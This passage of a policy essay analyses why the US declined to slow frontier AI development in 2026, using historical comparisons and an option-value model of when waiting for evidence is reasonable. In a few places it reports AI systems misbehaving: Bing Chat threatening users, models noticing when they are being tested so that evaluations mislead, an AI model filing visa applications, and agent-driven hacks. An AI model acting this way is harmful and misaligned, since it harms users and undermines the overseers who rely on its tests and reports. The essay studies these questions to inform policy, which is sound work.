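| Ozone, 1987 | Moderate | Low | Nearly, with substitutes expected | None | Binding cuts |
| US climate policy, 1997–2002 | Low | High | Yes, carbon taxes or limits | Developing countries, as economic competitors | A voluntary goal |
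| US housing boom, 2005 | High | High | Disputed | None | No action |
| Covid-19 in Britain, March 2020 | Low among official advisers | Very high | Yes, but untried in Britain | None | Late lockdown |
| US frontier AI, 2026 | High | High | No agreed way to enforce a slowdown | China | Reporting and voluntary controls, but no slowdown |

Governments acted promptly in four of the ten episodes: atomic research after 1941, recombinant DNA, swine flu and ozone. Prompt action correlated most closely with how much it looked likely to cost. All four were among the five episodes where action looked cheap or moderately expensive, rather than the five where it looked very expensive. In the fifth cheaper episode, early atomic research, governments had no ready remedy. Having a remedy wasn't enough by itself, since American senators knew how to tax carbon in 1997 but didn't.

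Disagreement is a weaker guide. Governments acted promptly in two of the four episodes with low disagreement and in two of the six with moderate or high disagreement. This difference fits the hypothesis, but reclassifying a single case could enlarge or reverse it. If the British lockdown counts as prompt, the figures become three out of four and two out of six, which looks like a substantial effect. If the swine flu programme counts as high disagreement, because scientists privately gave odds as low as 2%, the figures become one out of three and three out of seven, and the difference reverses.

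The result for cost is much weaker than it looks. If chance alone decided which four of the ten episodes led to prompt action, all four would fall in the cheap group only about once in 42 tries. But that figure holds only if the episodes are a random sample and the rater didn't know the outcomes, and neither is true here. The episodes are famous cases, picked because they had something to teach, and few people write histories of the many warnings that officials ignored and that turned out to be wrong. The ratings are also partly circular, because people tend to call a remedy "ready" once a government has used it, and an industry that wants to avoid regulation will say that the remedy is expensive. DuPont, for example, was far more pessimistic about substitutes for CFCs before 1986 than afterward.

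Most of the episodes are American and so share a constitution, but the number of veto players still varied. Fredrickson could issue guidelines on his own authority and Roosevelt could pay for secret research, while climate policy needed new laws or a treaty that the Senate would accept. Some of the four prompt responses might have failed if they had needed 60 votes in a Senate under pressure from a hostile industry.

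### The reasons Washington gave

If American officials had been using expert disagreement as an excuse in 2026, we would expect them to have mentioned it, as President Bush did in 2001 when he cited incomplete science as a reason to reject the Kyoto Protocol. But officials in September 2026 talked mostly about China. Trump came closest to a scientific argument when he spoke of "things that won't happen", and he named no expert as his source. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said "we can put guardrails" in the same remarks, so he wasn't rejecting every kind of rule.

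The race with China may have been the real reason for the delay, and the administration was at least consistent in citing it. Derek Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, notes that officials kept raising the fear of Chinese dominance even after a series of hacks by AI agents. A slowdown by one country could also plausibly help the other. A security company owner told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too, and Beijing had dismissed the American companies' appeals as "fearmongering".

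But fear of falling behind doesn't fully explain Trump's position. A leader with that fear should want an agreement that restrains both sides, at least if inspectors could verify it. Trump had just finished a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed on a way to communicate about AI safety. Yet on 26 September, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He apparently wanted to keep the lead rather than use it to allow more time for safety. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

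The influence of industry lobbying is harder to assess because AI companies and executives wanted different things. The political fund Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, some of it from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A year later, OpenAI was calling for mandatory safety requirements. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund received no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections, when groups favouring AI safety had become major spenders. Money may have helped to set the original policy in 2025, but it is a poor explanation for why Trump kept that policy in September, when the heads of three leading developers were publicly asking him to change it. Some of them had only recently started asking, however. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin,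 2026) reports that in June some AI executives who had supported deregulation were complaining that Trump's improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed.

The administration's preferences also predated the warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #170* reports that an executive order on AI nearly failed in the spring after Trump's adviser David Sacks and others intervened against it. On the day of the September accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

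### After the incidents and the elections

The administration changed its policy in October, although experts were no closer to agreeing. In mid-September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, had judged that major safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. The visa applications from an Anthropic model were a minor incident, but they were enough to prompt a duty to report incidents. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

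This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account better than the hypothesis about disagreement. Officials could want AI models to stop filling in government forms without believing any forecast about an intelligence explosion. The incident also embarrassed the government itself, unlike the July attack on Hugging Face, which hit a private company. The administration softened in another way that month, dropping its request that American developers not give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

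All of these steps imposed only a small burden, which fits the comparison of cases. A duty to report incidents adds very little work for a developer, and sharing a model with British testers may delay the developer by a few weeks. None of the steps required Trump to give up any of the lead over China.

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the result lets Democrats start investigations, bargain over spending and block nominees. Three days after the election, the White House cancelled a panel with technology leaders including Zuckerberg and Huang, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026).

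Timing alone can't show how much the election contributed to the stronger bills that followed, because METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, two days after the vote. Politicians received a political shock and the most alarming evidence yet in the same week. It is also unclear what the election result shows about voters' views on AI. In a poll cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Was this the AI election?*, fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. They thought AI mattered more than that figure implies but less than safety groups claimed. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI affected votes indirectly, through worries about the economy and corruption, and expect the winning party to split over what to do next.

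The new bills went further than the September debate. Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act is the first to deal directly with the speed of development. It would let federal officials make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, and keep people meaningfully involved in the work. In effect, officials could ban fully automated AI research. But the bill has only one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

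Trump's veto would probably still be decisive. He had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, though Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he might reconsider on AI, where the two parties agree more than usual. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to favour lighter rules. An override takes two-thirds of both houses, so a strict law would need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind.

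### If the experts had agreed

The best argument that agreement would have changed the outcome is that it would have swayed people who were undecided. Senators like Cruz and Thune said they took the danger seriously, and few of them could judge the technical arguments themselves. If LeCun, Huang and other prominent sceptics had joined Hinton and Bengio, Speaker Johnson would have found it much harder to call the fears overstated, and Trump's advisers would have had to tell him that every leading scientist disagreed with him. The atomic case suggests that expert agreement can move a government. Roosevelt's officials did little about the uranium question for two years, then acted quickly when a credible group told them that a bomb was feasible.

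Disagreement may also have slowed the search for a remedy. Several bills would have required developers to build a kill switch. According to Giella, Bill Gates dismissed that debate as a sign of how "nontechnical" some participants were and wanted compulsory monitoring instead. A legislator who accepts the danger can still hesitate when respected people disagree about what to do. If experts had agreed on the danger years earlier, they might have had an enforceable plan ready by September.

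Disagreement could also matter in many ways that nobody mentions. Officials may leave an issue off the agenda of a policy lunch because experts dispute it, and they would not explain this in public because nobody would ask.

The argument that disagreement is an excuse is stronger in Trump's case, and his own words are the best evidence for it. When he refused to put "brakes" on AI on 26 September, he compared the fears to global warming, which he also called a hoax. Climate scientists agree about global warming more than AI researchers may ever agree about AI, and that has not persuaded him. Similar agreement about AI probably wouldn't have persuaded him either, especially when acting on it meant slowing an industry he called a "Golden Goose".

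The public's beliefs are further evidence against the hypothesis. In September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers", according to polls in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. A few weeks later, Quinnipiac found much less trust in the same executives, but people can believe a particular warning from someone they generally distrust. Either way, a large part of the public already believed what a united group of experts would have told them, and the government still refused to slow down.

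Members of Congress also disagreed about matters that had nothing to do with science. Cruz wanted federal rules to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding the states if the federal standard was weak, Roll Call reports. Even if AI researchers had fully agreed about the danger, Cruz and Cantwell would still have disagreed about who should regulate AI.

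A united scientific community probably wouldn't have produced a slowdown in 2026. Trump had the power to block one, he had preferred speed before the warnings came, and he dismisses a much firmer consensus on climate. Agreement could well have made a difference to lighter measures, such as compulsory testing or independent evaluators, which were cheap and already had support in both parties. Those bills needed a few more senators to treat them as urgent, and experiments on divided experts suggest that agreement could achieve about that much. The race with China gave Trump little reason to nationalise AI companies, because they were already building the AI he wanted. The race with Germany had led Roosevelt to take control of atomic research because no private company was going to build the plants.

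A report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models may soon test this reading. The Super Intelligence Force commissioned it at its first meeting, in October, according to Hashim and Irwin. The force's members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), so the findings will go to people close to the president, much as the MAUD Committee's conclusions went to Bush, who took them to Roosevelt. If the government's own experts conclude that people could lose control of AI within a few years and Trump then agrees to limit the pace of development, disagreement was a bigger obstacle than his remarks about climate change suggest. If he still refuses after such a finding, it will be much harder to blame the sceptics.

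## When is waiting for more evidence reasonable?

A president may be sensible to put off a costly decision until his own experts report, because waiting can save the government from paying for protection it turns out not to need. Waiting is a mistake if the evidence arrives too late to use, or never arrives. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when waiting is worthwhile, but the answer depends on numbers that AI experts dispute.

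### The value of an open choice

The basic idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out its simplest form, in which a planner can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn the land's value before the second chance to build.

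Suppose a dam in a valley will turn out to be worth either 10 more than the wild valley or 8 less, with equal chances. The dam is worth 1 more on average, so a planner who looks only at averages would build it today. But a planner who waits can build in the good case and leave the valley alone in the bad one, which is worth 5 on average. The difference is the option value:

option value = average result of choosing after learning − best average result of choosing before

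The option value here is 5 − 1 = 4, so the planner should wait unless the dam would earn more than 4 in the meantime. Option value is never negative, because the planner can ignore useless information.

In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business. Suppose a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 today and, from next year, will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money. Fisher argued that the two theories are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014) later showed in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that they measure slightly different things. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the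 net value of waiting. In both, waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something by doing so.

Option value arguably favours slowing AI development over doing nothing. A planner can keep the valley by doing nothing, but companies will go on building AI if the government doesn't act. A government can usually lift a slowdown, whereas nobody could reverse the decision to build an AI system if people permanently lost control of it.

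The OECD notes that the harms of a policy can be irreversible too. A slowdown might give China a lead that the United States could never win back. It might also create powers of inspection and control that officials refuse to give up. Option value is therefore a reason to wait as well as a reason to act, and a government has to compare the two kinds of permanent loss. Extinction is worse, because a country that loses its lead or gains an overbearing regulator still has people who can try to repair the damage. The difference is smaller if the rival is an authoritarian state that could use advanced AI to make its rule permanent.

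### A simple model

Suppose a government can take a precaution now at a cost of *c*. Without the precaution, a disaster that costs *L* will happen with probability *p*. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real and need to pay for the precaution only if it is. But if the danger is real, there is a probability *q* that it will be too late to act.

cost of acting now = *c*

average cost of waiting = *p* × [*qL* + (1 − *q*)*c*]

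Waiting is cheaper when

*q* < *c*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*p*(*L* − *c*)]

The top of the fraction is the average saving from waiting, which comes from avoiding an unnecessary precaution. The bottom is the average extra loss if waiting always meant missing the chance to act. The table assumes that a disaster costs 100 and a precaution costs 2.

| Belief that the danger is real (*p*) | Average cost of waiting if *q* is 10% | Waiting is cheaper if *q* is below |
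|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 2% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 39% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 100% |

At 2%, the precaution costs as much as the average loss it would prevent. For anyone whose estimate is lower, it costs more than that loss, so it is not worth buying without new evidence.

AI experts' estimates cover this whole range and more. Two officials could agree on the losses from a slowdown, the size of the disaster and the chance of being too late, and still reach opposite conclusions without either being careless. If *q* is 10%, an official who puts the danger at 20% should act now, while one who puts it at 10% should wait.

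If the chance to act has a 2% probability of disappearing each month, the official who puts the danger at 10% can wait about ten months, while the one who puts it at 50% can wait only one. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, which corresponds to a *q* of about 5%, so only the first official should wait for another study like it. In a simulated AI crisis run by RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

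A real slowdown might cost much more than the precaution in the table. If *c* were 20 instead of 2, the official at 50% could wait as long as *q* was no more than 25%, and the one at 20% would have no reason to act before the evidence came in. Much of the argument between Amodei and the White House could therefore be about the size of *c*, even if nobody put it that way.

### When the evidence never comes

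The model assumes that the precaution works. If a slowdown had only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the limits on *q* would roughly double, to about 4% for the official at 50% and 38% for the one at 10%. A critic who thinks a slowdown can't be enforced has a good reason to wait, even if they share Hinton's fears.

It also assumes that officials know how damaging a slowdown would be, and that this doesn't depend on when it starts. An early slowdown might be poorly targeted, because researchers will understand the danger better later and may have AI tools to help them target a restriction. A late one might have to be much harsher. The first effect is a reason to wait and the second is a reason to act early, but nobody has measured either.

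The most doubtful assumption is that waiting reveals the truth. Let *e* be the probability that it does, and suppose an official who has learned nothing by the end of the wait takes the precaution anyway. The limit becomes

*q* < *e* × *c*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*p*(*L* − *c*)]

For the official at 10%, a 50% chance of useful evidence cuts the limit from 18% to 9%. If there is no chance of useful evidence, the limit is zero, and waiting only adds the risk of being too late. The official should then decide on the evidence available, which might mean acting now or dropping the matter.

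The Forecasting Research Institute's long debate between sceptics and worried experts gives some reason to expect a low *e*. Answering one of the best questions its participants could find would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. If *e* were also one in twenty, the limit for the official at 10% would fall to about 1%. The comparison is loose because an official can learn something useful even if the experts still disagree. Still, anyone who proposes waiting until the experts agree should explain what would lead them to agree.

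### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks comes in slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

Part of the delay is scientific, because researchers can't yet give a reliable numerical assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and tests before release often fail to predict what happens afterwards. In one study cited in the report, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as the more reliable versions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a reassuring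 test result may mean less as they improve.

The rest of the delay comes from incentives. Developers know what went wrong in their own laboratories and have commercial reasons to keep it private. A company that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. More research money wouldn't solve either problem, and a government that simply waits may be no better informed a year later.

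Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because a document that warns of a fault can lose them a lawsuit. Even an accurate record of success may mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before it was destroyed during a launch.

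Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, much as a food company may be banned from using an ingredient. Process rules govern how the developer goes about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

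This argument is persuasive for paperwork and inspections, but it gives much less support for a slowdown, which is about as substantive as a rule can be. By the same argument, a government might reasonably postpone a slowdown while it collected evidence, provided it really was collecting evidence.

### A high standard for big commitments

Casper and colleagues were responding partly to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted AI policy to rest on scientific understanding. Bommasani and colleagues argued that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before a government adopts "highly committal" policy. They called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

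The model partly supports this, because a highly committal policy has a large *c*, which makes waiting more attractive. Marginal risk is also a sensible test for many misuses of AI, such as using it to find information that is already in a library. It is less useful for an intelligence explosion, because there is no existing technology to compare it with.

Casper and colleagues found the proposed milestones too vague to tell when anyone had met them, and feared that others would use the article to justify delay. They also complained that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed business ties. The article later acknowledged that some had unlisted affiliations. Business interests are a reason to check an argument but don't refute it, whether they belong to these authors or to the company leaders who warn about AI.

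The history of such arguments partly supports their fear. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, since the table shows that an official with no wish to delay can have good reason to wait. But an official who wants to stall can make the same demand, so the demand alone doesn't show whether an official is stalling.

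### Resilience and open options

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the whole table. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, they argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past cases exist to calibrate them. An official can't compare *q* with a limit that depends on *p* if *p* is only a guess.

They prefer to make society resilient, which helps against many dangers. That could mean more secure power grids and hospitals, or public agencies able to respond to an unfamiliar attack. In the model, resilience reduces *L*. If it halved the loss from 100 to 50, the official at 10% could accept a *q* of up to 38% instead of 18%. Resilience can therefore allow more time for evidence to arrive. RAND argues that resilience matters more as AI risk becomes more severe, because a country's survival may then depend on its ability to recover from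 disruption.

But resilience means surviving a shock and recovering, and the worst outcome in this debate allows no recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it. Someone who thinks that outcome is likely will want to prevent it as well as prepare for lesser disasters. A government that refuses to estimate *p*, but spends on hospitals and leaves AI training unregulated, is still acting as if the probability of losing control were low.

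RAND has also published the fullest case for keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its strategy, called "Freedom of Action", which starts from five things nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether rival countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
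- whether a government could suppress dangerous AI programmes at home or abroad

The best strategy differs for each combination of answers. RAND therefore recommends paying now for things that several strategies need, such as ways to verify an agreement, regulators who understand the technology, and emergency plans. Clark, who works at Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

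This applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to a whole government, and it shows that keeping an option open costs money. A country with no way to check whether a rival has stopped training doesn't really have the option of a treaty. The strategy's weakness is that some options expire while a government is keeping others open. If the United States races ahead to protect its lead, it may lose the chance to negotiate before anyone builds a dangerous system.

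Keeping options open also doesn't settle whether to slow down. In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) seek to make an all-out race less dangerous through resilience while avoiding disruption to American progress. A supporter of a slowdown could accept most of their precautions and still think they left out the main one, slowing down.

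### Measures for both camps

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) recommends beginning with "no-regret steps". "Low-regret" is more accurate, since every measure costs something. A low-regret measure is one that a government would be glad to have if the danger were real and would barely regret paying for if it weren't.

Incident reporting fits this description well. It costs a developer little, and both sides expect to learn from it. Sceptics expect the reports to show ordinary security failures, while worried experts expect them to show agents pursuing goals nobody gave them. In the model, reporting raises *e*, the chance of useful evidence. If *e* rose from 50% to 75%, the official at 10% could accept a *q* of 14% instead of 9%. But a reporting system records what has already gone wrong, so it can't give much warning of a danger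 whose first serious incident would leave no chance to recover. Companies will also report less if their reports are used against them in court.

Outside evaluation can find problems earlier, but its results are easy to over-interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testers with limited time or access often miss faults, so a clean result doesn't show that the risk is low. Officials who treat an evaluation as a certificate of safety could end up worse informed than if there had been no evaluation. Evaluations are most useful when the evaluators also publish what they were unable to examine.

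Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 article also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues note that it gave regulators no particular role in them. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether the law should compel companies to provide this information, not about which information is worth having. Companies complain that compulsory measures are a burden and may lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that if the information later persuades legislators to adopt stricter rules, that would be a proper use of evidence.

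The third measure is an *if-then commitment*, an advance agreement on what a government or company will do if a particular sign appears. For example, a developer could commit to tightening security and restricting access if its model could give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions to policy responses, and Transformer noted that it closely resembled the if-then commitments that METR and Paul Christiano helped pioneer.

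A commitment to slow AI development if systems pass an agreed test can win support from people who disagree about the danger, because each expects it to cost a different amount. Suppose the slowdown would cost 20 units. For a sceptic who sees a 1% chance that systems will pass the test, the expected cost is 0.2. For a worried expert who sees a 50% chance, it is 10, but this expert also thinks the slowdown would be needed if systems passed.

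Agreeing early also saves time. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the chance to act had a 2% probability of disappearing each month, *q* would reach about 30% over those 18 months, even if Congress passed the bill on the day the evidence arrived. That is well above the 18% limit for the official at 10%. This official could still wait to impose a slowdown, but would be unwise to delay creating the power to do so.

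### When experts dispute the threshold

Many companies already have commitments of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's framework at the time covered AI self-improvement. In it, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the framework's highest level of danger until it had adequate safeguards, which is close to a slowdown agreed in advance.

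Waiting until a model crosses a set threshold depends on someone recognising that it has. This can be hard even when the threshold is a number, as with Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of the earlier pace. Estimates from METR's data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, and Cotra was more confident than Anthropic that the company had crossed the threshold. Experts who disagreed about the danger can continue that disagreement by arguing over the measurements.

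The result then depends on the burden of proof. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 doesn't trigger a rule that requires evaluators to prove that the pace has doubled, but it does trigger one that applies when they can't rule out a doubling. Several developers used the second standard in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that those models had crossed a threshold. That standard is safer, but it produces more false alarms and gives companies a reason to dispute the method or ask for a higher threshold.

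Rules can also go out of date. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used in training. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. A threshold fixed in law may therefore measure the wrong thing by the time it is needed, but one that regulators can easily revise is also easier to weaken.

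Someone must have authority to decide. Clark describes a research agenda on pacing AI. Its questions include who may declare that a threshold has been met, how much error is acceptable for the sake of speed, and whether a developer must fix the problem that set off the restriction or may simply try another route. A developer that makes the decision is judging its own case, and one sceptic can prevent any response if a committee of experts has to be unanimous.

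A disputed threshold could itself be dangerous between rival countries. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposal under which great powers would threaten to attack each other's AI projects to enforce limits, partly because the point at which a project becomes dangerous is hard to recognise. A government might misread a rival's progress and strike too early, or fail to deter the rival because neither side knew where the threshold was.

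Thresholds can still be useful, but a number alone is not enough. The rule should also specify what is measured, who decides, the deadline for deciding, and what happens if experts still disagree when it passes. A temporary restriction that lapses unless renewed would be a reasonable default. It would protect against acting too late, and its expiry date would partly address the worry that governments never give up such powers. The agenda cites nuclear power as a case where restrictions proved hard to undo.

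### Reasoned waiting and drift

A government that is waiting for good reasons should be able to show that it knows what evidence it is waiting for and is trying to get it. The table applies these two tests to Washington in early December 2026. The administration had rejected a slowdown rather than postponed one, so anyone defending its position as prudent waiting would need to find evidence that it met both.

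| Sign of reasoned waiting | The American position on a slowdown |
|---|---|
| Officials name the evidence that would change their minds | Trump, Johnson and Bessent named none when they rejected the idea |
| They pay for or require that evidence | Partly, through incident reports and a commissioned study of AI's risks |
| They estimate how long they can afford to wait | Their public replies gave no estimate |
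| They prepare the measure they might need | Voluntary safety controls, but no legal power to limit the pace |
| They set a date for deciding again | Deadlines for hiring auditors, but none for reconsidering a slowdown |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the government was learning. It would be more convincing if officials had said which findings would lead them to act, since a government can commission a study to avoid dealing with a question.

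Some signs that a government is waiting for evidence rather than stalling are easier to fake than others. A minister can set a review date and then let it pass. Preparing a measure is harder to fake because it takes money, staff and political effort that an official who only wanted to stall would rather not commit. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 without yet using it would have been an example of such preparation.

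The case for waiting is also weaker if demands for proof don't ease as the evidence improves, and they didn't ease in American climate policy between 1980 and 2001. If a government publishes its standard of proof before the evidence arrives, outsiders can easily see whether it later asks for more.
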